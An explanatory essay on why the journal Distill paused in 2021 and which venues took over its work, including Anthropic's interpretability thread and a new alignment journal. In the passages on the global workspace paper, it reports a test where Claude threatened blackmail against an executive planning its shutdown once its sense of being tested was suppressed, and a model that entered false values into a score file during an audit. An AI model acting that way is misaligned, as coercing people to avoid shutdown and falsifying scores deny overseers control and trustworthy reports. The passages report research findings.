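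Distill had also offered collaborators a neutral venue, but the editors argued that a website made for a single article could do the same. David Ha and his collaborators had shown this with an article on "world models", which are models that a program learns of its surroundings. They built the article's website with Distill's template and used GitHub's free website hosting.

The editors acknowledged that peer review at journals can catch errors, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback and make competing groups respond to each other's criticism, and that hiding names may make it fairer. But they questioned how well it did these things, and whether it was worth doing for the thousands of papers that only a few specialists read. They suspected that reviewers would catch more errors by concentrating on important and controversial papers.

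The advantages in speed and format are real, but the argument about incentives works best for authors who already know experts who can review their work. A student without well-connected colleagues can't easily arrange an informal expert review, and is the kind of author an editor can help most. By contrast, when Olah stopped adding deep learning tutorials to his blog in 2017, university courses around the world were already using some of them, and he could count on readers wherever he published next.

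Self-published articles can also be hard to find. Google Scholar tends to favor PDFs from scholarly journals, according to Oderinwale, who proposes a shared publisher that would register DOIs for individuals and small journals. This could partly solve the problem. A "Distill Arxiv" might have served as that publisher, but the editors did not say who would build it or pay for it.

### The risk of carrying on at half strength

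The editors had wanted a fast review process in which they worked closely with authors. Because they were burnt out, reviews had become much slower and more like those of a typical journal, and they were no longer sure the process was worth authors' time. They also worried that someone who could run a better journal might hold back because Distill already existed. Another worry was that people often cited Distill as a good example when discussing the future of machine learning publishing, although its editors no longer believed in the model and could not keep up the work.

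The editors' doubts about the review process deserve weight because they knew how slow it had become. Their idea that Distill discouraged competitors was a guess, and they named nobody who had held back because of it. Almost four years after the announcement, Oderinwale described Distill as having no successor. If the journal had been the main obstacle, somebody would probably have replaced it by then.

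But the pause was a poor test of this idea. Distill kept its name and website, and for the first year its editors left open the possibility of a return, so anyone thinking of starting a similar journal in 2021 had good reason to wait. If the editors' main concern had been to make room for others, they should have closed the journal outright or handed it to someone else.

### Burnout

Several volunteers had burned out over the previous few years, which the editors blamed partly on conflicting goals. They wanted to help authors but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write beautiful articles themselves but also to run an independent venue.

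The editors had also set themselves standards they could not meet, and readers saw little of the work they put into other people's articles. This left them with "a constant sense that we were falling short". They never settled how much they owed to someone who submitted an article, so it was never clear when an editor had done enough. They were volunteers who fitted the work around full-time research jobs, without the set hours a paid editor usually has.

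The editors thought the journal's structure was partly responsible for the burnout because it had affected more than one volunteer. This is plausible, but overwork could also exhaust several people, and the editors had described themselves as severely over capacity in 2018. Olah had also left OpenAI in December 2020 and was helping to start a new AI laboratory, which probably left him less time for Distill, although the editorial does not mention this.

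Relying on volunteers is normal for journals that charge neither readers nor authors. *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy* (2025) cites a worldwide survey of 1,379 editors of such journals, 60% of whom said volunteers were involved. It also cites a finding that these journals seldom pay for judging papers but more often pay for production and technical work. At Distill, volunteers helped with all of these tasks, including designing other people's diagrams. The editors' job was unusual more because it included that kind of work than because it was unpaid.

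### Output before the pause

A reader who knew only the publication record might not have guessed that the journal was in trouble. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists every month in which it published something:

| Year | Months with a publication | Months covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 4 (from September) |
| 2017 | 4 | 12 |
| 2018 | 3 | 12 |
| 2019 | 6 | 12 |
| 2020 | 10 | 12 |
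| 2021 | 7 | 9 (to September) |

By this measure, Distill was close to its busiest when it paused. It had published in each of the first five months of 2021, and its July issue contained the announcement of the hiatus.

Counting months gives one short article the same weight as several long ones, and in 2020 Distill began publishing many more short articles. Its editors had said in 2018 that they hoped to run more short articles on narrow topics. The Circuits thread alone produced nine articles in thirteen months. The thread's authors normally decided what went into it, so these articles should have required fewer decisions from the journal's editors.

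Distill's archive shows, however, that stand-alone articles became less frequent. The journal published nine from February 2019 to February 2020, or about one every six weeks, counting the adversarial examples discussion as one article. From March 2020 to the end of June 2021 it published five, or about one every three months, and Olah and Carter co-wrote two of those.

This fits the editors' account. They seem to have been publishing fewer full-length articles while the threads filled the schedule. However, a drop in submissions would have produced the same pattern, and many potential authors had other concerns in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

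### The options the editors did not take

The editors considered handing Distill to other people but decided against it. They thought much of the journal's value lay in its "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they preferred to preserve it as it was rather than let lower-quality editing dilute it. This is understandable, but it is in some tension with their worry that somebody else might run such a journal better. New editors could reuse the template, but not the name, the registrations or the readership that Distill had built over five years.

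In *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, one commenter thought Distill's problems were operational and "entirely fixable by money". The editorial does not discuss paying anyone. The commenter argued that senior researchers should not spend 50 hours on each draft when a journal could hire less senior machine learning practitioners, designers and web developers. Many such people were available, the commenter said, though money could not buy the founders' vision and prestige.

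Another commenter replied that Distill would need at least two full-time editors committed to its mission. Few people could do the work, which required a particular aesthetic sense as well as technical skill. A part-time editor who delegated it to junior staff would have to train and manage them, which for the first six months or so would take much more time than doing the work alone. The commenter thought an editor would have a much better chance with a skilled co-founder who shared the vision, a period of full-time work, and a plan for training others. The commenter later decided this reply had been too negative, and would have been excited to see someone fund another attempt.

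Judging by Distill's figures, one paid editor could have made a large difference. An editor who worked 1,600 hours a year and spent half of them on mentoring could spend 80 hours, the top of the range the editors reported in 2018, on each of ten articles. Distill published about six items a year. Rejected submissions would have used up some of the remaining time, but not necessarily all of it. The main reasons for a second editor would be to share decisions and to avoid having the same person mentor an author and judge the article.

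Finding such an editor would have been harder than finding the hours. Olah thought that he had plausibly been, for a while, the best person in the world at combining machine learning with drawing, although he was not exceptional at either. People with both skills could do well-paid research, as Distill's editors did, and might not have wanted to give it up to improve other people's articles.

The founders of a newer journal, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, have chosen to rely less on volunteers. *An Alignment Journal* describes their plans to pay reviewers and have one of them write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. *The Alignment Journal* lists a head of operations, who handles scheduling and finances, a software lead, and a parent organization. Similar staff could have done administrative work for Distill's editors, but would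 not have redrawn authors' diagrams.

Lower standards would have saved labor more directly. In another forum discussion, *Are there disciplines that would like preprints*, a commenter argued that Distill had asked for far too much and should perhaps have accepted more ordinary machine learning papers. The commenter suggested that a code notebook, lightly tidied and converted into a web page, might be better than a PDF even with mediocre writing and ugly diagrams. Distill's editors had reviewed their standards in 2018 and decided that a small, "bespoke" journal was fine as long as its content was outstanding. Olah regarded showing what authors could achieve with great effort as one of Distill's most valuable contributions, and a journal full of tidied notebooks would have done this poorly, though it could have published more.

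Oderinwale also suggests inviting contributions from a wider community, as Wikipedia does. But few readers might contribute. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on arXiv papers, have no comments.

In 2018 Distill's editors planned to expand slowly into other disciplines, with two editors for each new subject so that the work would never depend on one person. The archive shows no such expansion. Distill could also have narrowed its scope, perhaps by dropping ordinary submissions and keeping only the threads and discussion articles, which Olah considered successful. The terms of the hiatus came close to allowing this, since existing threads could continue and the editors could still publish some commentary. But somebody would have had to organize it, and the journal published nothing more of either kind after September 2021.

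## Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread and what changed for circuits research

The last article in Distill's Circuits thread appeared in April 2021, almost three months before the journal began its hiatus in July. Existing threads remained open during the hiatus, but the circuits researchers added nothing more to theirs.

The team had begun to break up before that. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Five of the thread's nine articles came out over about ten weeks in early 2021, after he had left, so the team was probably finishing work it had already started. The Distill group did not move to Anthropic together. In the acknowledgments of a September 2022 paper, Anthropic's interpretability team still thanked Carter, Cammarata and Goh separately from its own colleagues. Carter had joined Anthropic by April 2024.

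At Anthropic, Olah's team studied transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, instead of vision models. The team built a website for this work, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and posted exercises and informal videos there on 17 December 2021. The site's first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, followed on 22 December.

On the home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's team explained that it would previously have submitted interactive articles to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, the team copied David Ha's approach of making a website for a research project. The hiatus affected where circuits research appeared, but it probably did not end the earlier series. It can't have surprised the researchers much, because Olah had helped draft the announcement.

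The team did not explain why it stopped publishing in the old thread, which was open to articles on circuits in any neural network. One likely reason is that Distill had designed the thread for short articles on narrow topics, while the first transformer paper set out a general mathematical framework.

### What the thread publishes

Anthropic's team publishes full papers, preliminary notes, essays and research tools on the site. One early tool, PySvelte, helped researchers working in Python make interactive web diagrams. Since May 2023 the team has also published "Circuits Updates", which collect small results and unfinished ideas.

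RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated account that relays the site's feed, lists 54 posts up to July 2026, leaving out a link to the original Distill thread:

| Year | All posts | Circuits Updates | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (December only) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 2025 | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 (to July) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

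That is about one post a month, compared with one article every six weeks in Distill's thread. Without the updates, Anthropic's rate drops to about one every seven weeks, slightly slower than Distill's. Even this slightly overstates Anthropic's output, since four of the five posts from 2021 were tools, exercises or videos, and two from 2025 were links to another Anthropic site. But some of its papers are very long, and one from July 2026 has at least 88 figures.

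In each update, the team asks readers to treat the results as early work, not as a mature paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April edition, compared them to "those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. The team expected to publish more about some of the results, but considered others too minor ever to become papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the June edition, made the same request.

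One of the April 2024 items, by Jack Lindsey, tested whether a small language model actually uses the features that sparse autoencoders find, which people can name. Lindsey switched off or doubled individual features and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. These changes had an unusually strong effect compared with other changes to the model's activity. The item shows the value of the format, because the result was preliminary but useful to anyone about to spend months studying such features.

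In the same update, the team gave its current recipe for training sparse autoencoders and acknowledged that it had not tested every choice in the recipe. It also described an idea for a better autoencoder that it did not expect to return to for a few months, and suggested that someone else might investigate it. Distill's editors had worried about the pressure to hold back early results. The updates largely remove that pressure because readers know not to expect a finished paper.

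The updates get some editing. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) named a team member as the editor of an item by two colleagues. The team called the updates monthly but published only seven that year.

### The two threads compared

Anthropic's thread kept Distill's interactive style but changed most of the arrangements around it:

| | Distill's Circuits thread | Transformer Circuits Thread |
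|---|---|---|
| Who could contribute | Anyone, through an open chat channel | Anthropic's team and people it chooses to work with |
| Who decided | The thread's earlier authors, or an uninvolved editor if they disagreed | Anthropic |
| Who reviewed | People who commented on drafts; no named reviewers | Colleagues, plus invited outsiders for some papers |
| Public criticism | One signed comment | Signed comments and replications for some papers |
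| Host | A volunteer-run journal | The authors' employer |
| Permanent identifier | DOI | None in the team's suggested citations, which give a web address |
| Networks studied | Mainly public vision models | Small test models and Anthropic's own language models |

In practice, the threads differed less in openness than they appear to in the table, because one OpenAI team did almost all the work on Distill's thread. But outsiders could at least talk to that team in the chat channel. Anthropic's home page offers no such channel and mentions only possible future collaborations with other institutions.

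Outsiders can still publish in Anthropic's thread through a job or fellowship at the company. The June 2026 update includes work from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team also discusses other groups' research. In April 2024 it summarized a method for tracing circuits of autoencoder features and pointed out a weakness. The method treats whatever the autoencoders fail to explain as part of the circuit, so even an autoencoder with no features would appear to give a small, complete circuit, though nobody could interpret it. These discussions bring other groups' work to the thread's readers, but Anthropic chooses the work and writes the review.

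Distill registered a DOI for its Circuits thread and listed all nine participants in alphabetical order, so that people could cite the series. Anthropic's suggested citations name the Transformer Circuits Thread where a journal's name would normally go. Other researchers have adopted this, including the AI company Goodfire, which cited the thread the same way when it replicated one of Anthropic's methods. The site therefore gets some of the recognition Distill had sought by registering as a journal. This fits the 2021 editors' view that formal journal status matters little, but it is weak evidence that the view holds for less famous authors, who can't rely on readers knowing their website.

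Distill's license lets anyone copy the Circuits articles, and their source files are on GitHub, so the articles could survive even if the journal's site disappeared. Anthropic doesn't state a license or describe an archive on its thread's home page. At least one of the thread's papers, on how Claude represents emotions, is also on arXiv, but a PDF would lose any interactive diagrams.

### The global workspace paper of July 2026

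On 6 July 2026 the team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something that works like conscious access in people. According to global workspace theory, most of what the brain does is automatic, but a small selection of information enters a shared "workspace" where many other processes can use it. People can usually put this information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns inside Claude that made it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

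A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer reads and updates. The team calculated how a tiny change to *h* in layer *k*, at position *t*, would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones. It then averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₖ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*k*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

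Multiplying *h* by *J*ₖ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's last step then turns the result into a score for every token, which gives a ranked list of words that Claude is, on average, disposed to say. The team calls the method a Jacobian lens because a table of effects like *J*ₖ is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

Averaging matters because a pattern may lead to a word in only one context. Suppose strengthening one pattern raises the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three prompts, while strengthening another raises it by 3, 0 and 0. The two patterns look equally important in the first prompt, but their averages are 2 and 1, so the lens links "spider" more closely to the first pattern.

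Anthropic's shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes several tests of whether Claude uses these patterns. In one, Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

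Another test used a passage in Spanish. After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. This suggests that Claude uses the workspace to answer questions about the language, but not for the more automatic task of writing in it.

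Gurnee and colleagues included a version of the interactive display they had used in their research. In one example, Claude has to count to five while introspecting deeply. Readers can see the lens's top word for each token and layer, and pin a word to follow its rank. The words "halfway" and "done" appear inside the model as it counts, although it never writes them. Because the researchers already needed this display for their work, publishing it probably took much less effort than designing a separate diagram for readers, as many Distill authors had to do.

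The method can find only concepts that match a single token, and the team believes it captures the underlying workspace only approximately and incompletely.

### Who checked the paper

Anthropic invited experts in neuroscience, AI consciousness research, and interpretability to comment on the paper, and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

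Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the paper. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing. In their first draft, they pointed out that Anthropic had not shown that information enters Claude's workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts for people. Anthropic then added an analysis showing that when Claude read something ambiguous, its early layers represented the ambiguity, while the workspace in later layers quickly settled on one meaning.

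Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the finding that the workspace could hold about 25 concepts at once, since human working memory usually holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that many of the words could be grouped into about six separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache put their discussion of the later findings in italics, so readers can see how the paper developed in response to their questions. Readers rarely see such exchanges between authors and reviewers.

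Dehaene and Naccache also posted their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), on their own site. They called the finding a landmark, but they had a stake in it, because the paper they were commenting on supports the usefulness of their theory. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, the commentators from AI consciousness research, also admired the work but did not consider the case for a global workspace conclusive.

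The third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With two junior researchers, he tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Finding and swapping concepts in multilingual tests | Replicated |
| Tests using typos | Replicated |
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
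| Asking the model to hold something in mind | Moderate success |
| Questions that need two factual steps | Inconclusive |
| Planning poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The results on the two-step questions were inconclusive because they had a simpler explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne may first represent France and then Paris, but it could also combine a general representation of "Frenchness" with "capital city" in one step. Swapping "France" for another country would change the answer either way. In Anthropic's experiments, changing the intermediate representation in the relevant layers worked better than changing the final answer, which is evidence for two steps, but on Qwen the reverse was true.

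Nanda still found the main claim persuasive, though not all the details. He thought the failures in poetry and arithmetic could be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model. Outside researchers can't settle this by repeating the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic has not released its weights. The original Circuits thread mostly covered InceptionV1, so a skeptic could examine the same network. The loss for outside checking is substantial, but it comes from studying a commercial model and would remain if Anthropic published in a journal.

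Nanda also questioned an experiment on blackmail. In a fictional test, Claude learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude normally did not threaten the executive, and its workspace contained the words "fake" and "fictional". When the team suppressed such patterns, Claude sometimes made the threat. Anthropic thought Claude's good behavior might have depended partly on knowing it was in a test. Nanda thought there was probably a real effect, but that the intervention might also have worked by making Claude less likely to say those words, which would have influenced the rest of its response.

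The replication took fairly little work. Anthropic had used 1,000 prompts to calculate the lens, but its tests showed that ten worked almost as well. Nanda's team used 25, and reported that an AI coding agent could reproduce the method pretty well from the paper, although people should check the result. Beyond replicating the method, the team found that when Qwen processed an ambiguous sentence, the lens often showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean?", and suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at recognizing puns and poems. These results are preliminary, but the team got them from an advance draft before the paper was public.

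Nanda was independent of the authors, but he had worked with Olah at Anthropic on the same research program, according to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. Distill's editors had found that such connections are hard to avoid in a small field.

People who had not been invited could also test the method, because Anthropic released code and worked with Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, on a demonstration using open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, written by someone outside Anthropic, reproduced a small example and concluded that the paper did not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Neuronpedia has also supported outside work with Anthropic's earlier circuit-tracing method, which Goodfire replicated.

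In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic's team invited comments and replications from outside researchers and published them beneath two papers. The team credited two Distill projects as the inspiration, the Circuits thread and a discussion of adversarial examples. People at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere replicated parts of the 2022 paper. A DeepMind researcher solved a simple case exactly and found a type of solution that the team had not noticed.

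The workspace paper received more public scrutiny than any of Distill's nine circuits articles. The 2019 discussion is a better comparison, but the journal's editors chose the commentators for that discussion, whereas Anthropic chose them for its own paper. All three groups of commentators praised the paper and made serious, specific criticisms, but readers can't know whether a neutral editor would have invited harsher critics.

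### What researchers gained and lost

The most obvious gain was paid time. Distill had relied on volunteers with other jobs, while Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members in April 2024, ten of them hired in 2023. The team could also publish papers as soon as it was satisfied with them. Dehaene and Naccache were still discussing the workspace paper with Lindsey in early June, and it came out about a month later. At Distill, outside review alone could take three months.

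But the growth of Anthropic's team concentrated the field in one company. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, and its team held about a third of them. The topics the team chose for the thread could therefore influence a large part of the field.

Some people also distrust research that a company publishes about its own product. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective criticizing the workspace paper, complains that there is less and less difference between press releases and research. It compares rapid, massive releases to the debating tactic of making more arguments than an opponent has time to answer. It also argues that the workspace Anthropic found is an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness.

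The complaint about length is fair, because a critic writing alone can't quickly check a paper with dozens of experiments, and most readers may have moved on by the time a careful reply appears. An editor could have asked for a shorter paper or several papers. The charge that the work is unfalsifiable is less convincing when applied to the whole paper, because Nanda's team tested several of its practical claims on another model, and some failed. Those tests don't show that the workspace tracks consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues did not claim that it tracks subjective experience.

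Anthropic has also published results that make its models look worse. The summary of the workspace paper describes how Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file during a pre-release audit instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model entered false values. Publishing this example is some evidence that the thread is not mainly advertising, although the example also shows off Anthropic's method.

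Researchers can have good reasons not to publish. In the 2023 interview, Nanda said that interpretability findings might help companies build more powerful AI faster than they help to make it safe. He was most worried about work that could directly improve the largest models, and less worried about explanations of particular circuits or research on small models. He mentioned a paper that compared the design of a new type of neural network with induction heads, a mechanism Anthropic had described in 2022 for tracking connections across long texts. Nanda thought Anthropic's work might have inspired the design, and was unhappy about that.

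A journal could not force a company to publish such findings either, and Distill's Circuits thread also came from researchers at an AI company, OpenAI. But the thread studied InceptionV1, which OpenAI did not sell, while much of Anthropic's recent research concerns models it sells. When Anthropic withholds a result about Claude, outsiders can't tell whether it did so for safety, for commercial reasons, or because the experiment didn't work.

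## Other venues that took on parts of Distill's work

After Distill stopped, nobody set up a replacement that did everything it had done. Researchers can now submit interactive articles to a visualization workshop and blog posts to a machine learning conference, while circuits papers go to the same venues as other papers. In October 2026, a journal opened for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). The new journal avoids several of the problems that wore out Distill's editors, but it would probably have rejected most of the Circuits thread.

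### Interactive articles at VISxAI

VISxAI, the workshop that Distill's editors recommended to authors in 2021, has met every year since 2018 at IEEE VIS, a large visualization conference. Its organizers invite "explainables", their word for articles and notebooks that explain an AI technique through interactive graphics. Authors can use any format, and the organizers suggest a Distill-style post as one option. They can also submit a conventional paper, but the explainable has to stand on its own and reviewers can ignore the paper, so authors don't need the "proxy paper" that Distill's founders had complained about.

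VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) lists twelve explainables in its program, and the *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025) lists nine. Some entries are close to the subject of the Circuits thread, such as one from 2024 that follows a vision model from its overall architecture down to a single neuron.

VISxAI also makes decisions quickly. In 2025, authors heard back about five weeks after the deadline, though anyone who missed it had to wait a year. The workshop named its best submissions every year from 2018 to 2024, while Distill apparently never awarded its own prize.

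VISxAI's four organizers in 2025 worked for Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and Apple. Another 19 people served on the program committee or reviewed. The workshop advertises no pay for any of them, so their employers presumably pay for their time, much as Google Brain did for Distill's founders. The workshop has lasted longer than Distill did, probably because it takes less work to run. The organizers choose and present finished work once a year, and they don't offer to redraw contributors' diagrams. IEEE VIS accepted a ninth workshop for its 2026 conference in Boston, with live demonstrations and group discussions planned alongside the explainables.

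### Reviewed blog posts at ICLR

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, has had a blog post track since 2022. Reviewers assess submissions, and the conference publishes accepted posts on a shared website. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 asked for posts that review past work, reinterpret a known technique or discuss problems such as reproducibility. An earlier call also invited posts about ideas that the authors had tried without success, which are hard to publish as ordinary papers.

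ICLR's blog track is close to the "adapter" that Distill's founders had wanted. It also has an advantage over Distill, because a machine learning hiring committee will know ICLR but may not know a small online journal. The committee could still decide that a post in the blog track counts for less than a paper.

The track borrowed Distill's look but rejected its working methods. The sample post in ICLR's *A more open process* uses a page layout named "distill", yet ICLR tells authors that it wants to avoid "heavily engineered, professionally-made blog posts" and cites Distill's figure of more than 100 hours as an example. It prefers ideas and clear writing to animated graphics.

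Favoring posts that are mostly text is a sensible lesson to draw from Distill's history, because such posts take much less time to produce and reviewers can judge them without design skills. But the track also discourages the kind of article for which people remember Distill. Goh's sliders for momentum, for example, would have taken more engineering than ICLR asks for.

ICLR has also barred authors from using a post to advertise their own or their lab's earlier publications. The rule guards against the suspicion that Distill's editors faced when they published their own work. But it would be awkward for a circuits team, because each article in the Distill series built on the team's previous ones.

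Writers submitted their 2026 posts by 7 December 2025 and had decisions by 21 February. The posts that ICLR (2026) published, including one by Zairah Mustahsan on the statistics of AI evaluations, are dated 27 April. The whole process therefore took under five months, including the wait for the conference. As is usual at machine learning conferences, the reviewers are volunteers and the authors write on their own or their employers' time.

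An author who wants more interactivity than this can still use Distill's free template on a personal website. The article then needs no one else's approval, but the author has to build it without help, and Oderinwale notes that individual researchers often lack the time and engineering support. A company can supply both, which is probably one reason so much of the interactive writing about circuits now comes from Anthropic.

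### Circuits papers from outside Anthropic

Most academic researchers who study circuits need conference papers for their careers, and competition for places has grown quickly. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026) gives these totals for the conference's main track:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,672 | 19,814 |
| Accepted papers | 3,703 | 5,340 |
| Acceptance rate | 31.7% | 27.0% |

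Submissions rose by 70% in a year. This gives reviewers more papers to get through, but the totals cover all of machine learning, so they don't show whether circuits papers do better or worse than others. For 2027, ICLR has limited every author to 20 submissions, and those it classes as new authors to one. A student limited to one submission might well choose something safer than a careful study of ten neurons.

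The founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened in October, think machine learning conferences reward short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding. They also describe the reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. They have an interest in saying so, since they are recruiting authors for an alternative. But the OpenAI circuits team had similar worries in 2020, when it expected some reviewers to ask for benchmarks that its work could not provide.

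Some independent evidence suggests that reviewers are in short supply. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals for its December 2026 conference and recruited 353.

Unfinished or narrow results are easier to place in a workshop. Researchers held workshops on mechanistic interpretability at ICML in 2024 and at NeurIPS in 2025. Such workshops have to compete for a place each time, and NeurIPS accepted only 102 of 477 proposals for 2026. BlackboxNLP (2026), a workshop on interpreting language models and similar systems, is better established and held its ninth meeting in Budapest on 29 October 2026.

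The Alignment Journal's founders complain that workshops filter poorly, cost a lot to attend and don't produce formal publications that help a career. The last point is too sweeping, because papers from the BlackboxNLP workshop go into the ACL Anthology, the standard archive for research on language processing, and can be cited like any others.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) may suit circuits research better than a conference does. The journal takes submissions all year and asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. A thorough account of ten neurons could meet that standard without beating any benchmark. TMLR also has a web-based format, Beyond PDF, that allows interactive figures. This makes it the closest to Distill's original offer of journal publication for interactive articles, though it doesn't provide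 the help Distill gave in making them.

Researchers who don't want to wait can post a preprint on arXiv or write for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. The Alignment Journal's founders grant that publishing there is extremely fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny. But they object that the rest get little expert review, partly because universities give no credit for informal comments. Distill's editors had also wanted reviewers to concentrate on important papers, but they saw this as a reason to rely on informal review, while the new journal's founders decided to pay reviewers in much the same situation.

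### How the Alignment Journal works

The Alignment Journal's founders announced it in 2026 and explained their plans in a series of public posts. They know Distill's history, and one of the posts calls its post-mortem "well taken". Many of their choices are the reverse of Distill's:

| | Distill | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Unpaid | Paid |
| Reports on accepted papers | Published in full | Private, with a published summary |
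| Earlier preprint | A possible obstacle | Required |
| Interactive diagrams | Central | Not planned |
| Money for running the journal | None on record | Philanthropic grants |

**Pay for reviewers.** The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. As a starting point, they suggested $100 plus $20 for each page, doubled if the review is excellent. A reviewer would earn another $100 for each week saved before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, one week early, would come to

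100 + (20 × 20) + 100 = $600

An excellent review of the same paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would come to

2 × (100 + 20 × 20) + (2 × 100) + 300 = $1,500

They thought paying reviewers an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that rate, the $125,000 raised for the Distill prize would have paid the reviewers of about 41 papers, roughly Distill's entire output if each article in its threads is counted separately.

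There is still little evidence that payment works. The founders had tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The conference's deadlines may explain the prompt first reports, and the organizers had not yet paid the reviewers when they described the results. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept payment, so the journal planned to let them direct it to a charity.

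Paying reviewers would also not have prevented the burnout among Distill's editors. The Alignment Journal does not pay its editors either, but its founders try to protect them by keeping the job small, so that an editor moderates a discussion and leaves the detailed work to reviewers.

Each accepted paper appears with a second abstract of perhaps 150 to 500 words, which one of the reviewers writes to help people decide whether to read the paper. The authors don't have to endorse this abstract. If they can't accept the wording and nobody finds a compromise, they can withdraw the paper.

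The examples from ODYSSEY are more candid than most abstracts. Daniel Herrmann, reviewing Abram Demski's paper on decision theory, praised its conceptual work but warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that some readers may find the proofs anticlimactic. Another reviewer called a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. Readers could have found similar judgments in Distill's public review logs, but only by reading the whole exchange.

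The founders chose to keep that exchange private because they think reviewers are less honest, and authors more defensive, in public. Distill's discussion of adversarial examples is a counterexample, since its critics were blunt and the authors conceded several points. But those critics had agreed to comment publicly on a famous paper, and each comment counted as a publication. A junior reviewer who criticizes an influential author in an ordinary review has more to lose and less to gain. The journal plans to name reviewers by default once it accepts a paper, so they get some credit without having to argue in public.

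The journal's eight senior editors control acceptance and editorial policy, whereas Distill had at most a handful of editors. The senior editors normally appoint an action editor to handle each paper, and all eight hear appeals. Seven senior researchers advise the journal, and an adviser can also agree to hear complaints against the editors.

The Alignment Journal also has clearer ownership. It belongs for now to Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that also runs a research fellowship, and is expected to become independent later. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for its first year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added money, and the company NTT Research gave in-kind support. One senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind, but most of the others work at universities or nonprofits. The journal is hard to mistake for one company's publication, although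 having only one year of secured funding is a concern.

Authors must post their paper on a public preprint server under their own names before the journal will consider it. This removes the pressure to hold back results until review is over, which Distill's rules created. The journal reviews PDFs and planned to convert accepted papers into web pages, so authors don't need to do any special formatting beforehand. Its founders thought interactive content would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit. That may be right for theorems, which make up much of the journal's intended content.

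*The Alignment Journal* announced on 22 October 2026 that anyone could now submit. That day, the journal's website listed four papers under review and none published. The journal invites readers to nominate themselves to review, and it had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for those papers. It had only just opened, so these numbers are little evidence of whether its approach works. None of the four papers reports findings from inside a trained network.

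### Whether the circuits articles would have been accepted

The Alignment Journal covers interpretability, but its editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model disappeared. A theorem or a conceptual argument precise enough to be refuted would qualify. The editors decline without review any interpretability paper that describes what its authors saw inside a model without also stating formally what such evidence can prove.

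Most of the Distill articles are descriptions without such a statement. Applied to the nine as they were published, the rule would probably have worked out as follows:

| Article | Its main claim | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Features and circuits can be understood, and they recur across models | Possible, unless the editors saw it as a position essay |
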